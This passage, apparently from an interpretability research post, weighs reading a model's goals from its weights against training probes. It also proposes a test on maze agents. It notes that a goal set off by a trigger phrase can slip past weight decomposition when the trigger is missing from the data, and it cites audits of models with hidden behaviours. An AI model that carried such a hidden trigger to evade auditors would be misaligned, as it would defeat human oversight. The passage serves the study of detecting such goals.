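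Cao and colleagues also point out that a matrix can be split up in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which of the resulting components the model uses. Every method above relies on data to choose between them. Even Bushnaq and colleagues' "static" measure of how strongly two attention pieces interact uses data to determine whether each piece's activation is usually positive or negative.

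The choice of data can also hide a goal. Suppose a model pursues a goal only after a trigger phrase, and the phrase never appears in the text used for the decomposition. The weights responsible for the goal would still be included in the sum of the components, but the losses would not favor putting them in a separate component.

Methods vary widely in how much data they need, though. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used the weights of GPT-2 small and a single text to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding text. Some of them had not been active on that text. A language model's inputs and outputs also have known meanings because they are words. Researchers can compare a neuron's output weights with the vector for each word in the vocabulary, although this is less informative for neurons whose effects pass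 through many later layers.

Reading a goal from weights requires different data from training a probe, although the objection is right that nobody can name a goal from numbers alone. Researchers would need examples with different targets to train a probe for the thermostat's target. They could read the target from the weights knowing only that the input is a temperature in Celsius, which they could establish from recordings of this one thermostat. Weights are therefore most useful when a goal is constant and no comparable network has a different one, because probes fail in that case.

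This advantage is still mostly theoretical for language models. None of the work above used weights alone to discover a previously unknown goal in a language model. Shone and Dunlap came closest, but they looked for behaviours that researchers had trained into the models, and they had the original models for comparison. The 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is also about a thousand times smaller than the models with hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*.

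A fairer test could be run now on small agents. Brown and Young's 108 maze agents have different preferences, which their choices reveal. One team could decompose an agent's weights using only mazes that contain a single object, so that the agent never has to choose. That team would then predict how the agent ranks the objects, and another team could check the prediction by offering the agent pairs of objects.
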